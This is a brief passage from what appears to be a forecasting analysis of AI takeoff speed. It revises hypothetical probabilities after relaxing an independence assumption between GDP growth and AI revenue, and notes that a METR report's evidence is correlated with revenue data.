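The independence assumption may also fail. In a gradual takeoff, strong AI sales and faster output growth would tend to come together, so quiet GDP would make steep revenue growth less likely. If this lowered the probability of steep revenue growth in a gradual takeoff from 50% to 40%, the original result would become 26%, 61% and 13%. METR's report can't simply be treated as a third independent observation either, because better models would raise both AECI scores and revenue.
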